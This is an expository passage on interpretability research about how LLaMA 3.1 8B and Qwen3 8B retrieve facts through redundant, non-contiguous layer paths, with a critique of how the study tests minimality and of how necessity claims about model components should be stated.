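In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for minimal sets of layers. For example, they asked which layers have to process the tokens of the name in "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" before the model can answer "German". They tested LLaMA 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3 8B, which has 36. For each model, they used 2,000 prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset that the model completes correctly.

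1. Locking: copy the name's residual state after some layer into all later layers, so that the model processes the name no further. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" sets the limit for the path.
2. Isolating: feed the name's embedding directly into the first layer of a candidate path, and each path layer's output directly into the next. Give the skipped layers the states from a run about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Other tokens that read from the skipped layers then get information about the wrong person.
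3. Searching: starting from the embedding, jump to the highest layer that keeps the answer right. Repeat from there until locking the latest output gives "German".

In the example, a jump from the embedding to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", while a jump to layer 4 preserves "German". The next jump reaches layer 8.

Hochman and colleagues then repeated the search without the limit from the first step, so a path could end at any layer. They call the resulting path an alternative path if it differs from the original, or primary, path.

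| | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average last layer that the primary path needs | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average length of primary path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Primary paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Average last layer of alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

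The model therefore needs several layers to prepare the name, and finishes early. The claim that paths are non-contiguous fits Qwen better than LLaMA, where two thirds of the paths skip no layers. LLaMA's paths end at layer 4.61 on average. If they were all unbroken, their average length would be 6.61, counting layer 0 and the embedding, and they are only 0.7 shorter than that.

Hochman and colleagues tested in four ways whether the state at the end of the path is necessary for the answer and whether it is sufficient. The table shows the share of prompts on which the model failed to give the right answer in each test.

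| Change at the name's tokens | LLaMA, primary | LLaMA, alternative | Qwen, primary | Qwen, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the state once the path has ended | 99.50% | 94.95% | 99.40% | 94.35% |
| Supply the final state to later layers only | 44.50% | 76.60% | 56.05% | 76.85% |
| Supply it to the path's layers and later ones | 34.45% | 48.25% | 53.20% | 64.55% |
| Supply it to every layer | 37.00% | 61.95% | 62.65% | 78.65% |

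Overwriting the state nearly always destroys the answer, so later layers need it. But the replacement comes from a prompt about another person, so it also supplies a competing answer such as "English". Some failures may come from that conflict rather than from the loss of "German", and a neutral replacement would help separate the two causes.

The final state alone is often not sufficient. It fails on 44.5% of LLaMA's primary paths and 56.05% of Qwen's. One reason is that other tokens read from the name before the path is complete. To detect this, Hochman and colleagues gave a path layer information about the wrong person but restored its output at the name. If the answer then failed, it must have depended on what other tokens read from the name at that layer. At least one layer had this role in 50.1% of LLaMA's primary paths and 63.8% of Qwen's, and in more than 80% of the alternative paths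 in both models.

### Whether the paths are minimal, and whether the model uses them

Hochman and colleagues call a path minimal if removing any of its layers would destroy the answer, and they present the search as a way to ensure this. The guarantee assumes that later layers don't spoil an answer that is already available. Suppose locking first works at layer 9, and the search returns a path through layers 4 and 8. The search must have rejected a direct jump from the embedding to layer 8, but it tested that jump with layer 9 still processing the name, whereas the finished path ends at layer 8. If layer 9 can spoil an answer that was available after layer 8, then layer 8 might be enough without layer 4.

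The search therefore guarantees minimality only if further processing never spoils a right answer, a form of monotonicity. The failure rates cast some doubt on this assumption. On Qwen's primary paths, supplying the final state to every layer failed more often than supplying it only to later layers, even though the second method left information about the wrong person in the lower layers. This is weak evidence, because a late state is an unusual input for an early layer, which could also cause failures. Dropping each layer of a finished path in turn would test minimality directly. The search also may not find the shortest path, because the longest first jump may produce a state that needs more steps afterwards, but Hochman and colleagues don't claim that it finds the shortest one.

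The alternative paths show that later layers can prepare the name when earlier ones receive information about the wrong person. Hochman and colleagues leave open whether later layers also do this on a normal run, and suggest that the paths could be unused remnants of training. The model still gives the right answer when locking stops all processing of the name at an early layer, which indicates that it doesn't need the alternative paths. That would make them a case of preemption, with the later layers in Billy's position. However, the test recorded only whether the model's top answer stayed the same, so later layers could still be strengthening that answer. Measuring the logit difference before and after locking would show whether they are.

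An alternative path can also share a layer with the primary one that both require, just as {A, B} and {A, C} share A. The alternatives use deeper layers on average, but the two paths may still overlap on a particular prompt. The layers are at least partly interchangeable, since on about a third of prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of the primary path to the end of the alternative and still get the right answer. There may be many more paths than a greedy search found, because it tries only a few of the possible combinations.

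Hochman and colleagues think this could explain why causal tracing predicted so poorly where edits succeed. An edit might work at any stage that the computation passes through, regardless of where the fact is stored. This is a conjecture, because they changed activations and not weights.

### What a claim of necessity has to specify

A component may be necessary on the prompts that a study used but not on slightly different ones, and sufficiency can also fail when the inputs change slightly. Hadad and colleagues found circuits in image classifiers by checking sampled inputs, then used formal verification to test whether the circuits stayed faithful for every input in a small neighbourhood. Only 9.5% to 46.5% did, depending on the dataset. When they used the verifier during the search, the resulting circuits always passed and were only slightly larger, but current verifiers cannot handle large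 language models.

The comparison prompt and the replacement value also affect the result. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the path's own latest state instead of states from a run about another person, LLaMA's alternative paths ended at layer 17.73 on average, rather than 13.93. Their average length changed much less, from 9.47 to 8.99. The number of layers the computation needs is therefore a more reliable finding than their depth.

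Mueller points out that studies usually measure continuous effects and then keep the components above some threshold, and that this step can create redundancy. Suppose three heads contribute 40%, 35% and 25% of a score and do not interact. If a right answer requires 80% of the score, all three are necessary. If it requires 60%, any two are sufficient and none is necessary, even though the heads behave exactly as before.

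Gao and Gao describe about 20 heads that write the class of each example sentence into the token of its label. None carries more than 5% of the effect, and removing six of them does no more harm than removing six random heads from the same layers. Together, the top 20 carry 64% to 92% of the effect. Judging the heads one at a time would therefore lead to the opposite conclusion from judging them as a group. The choice of unit also changes the conclusion in the three-head example, where B and C are necessary if treated as one component.

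A complete claim about name mover 9.9 could read as follows. In GPT-2 small, replacing this head's output with its value from a prompt with three unrelated names lowers the logit difference by an average of 0.294 over 1,000 pairs of indirect-object prompts, when later components can respond. That is about 8% of the 3.56 that Wang and colleagues measured for the intact model, so the head is necessary if a 5% loss counts as failure but not if the threshold is 10%.
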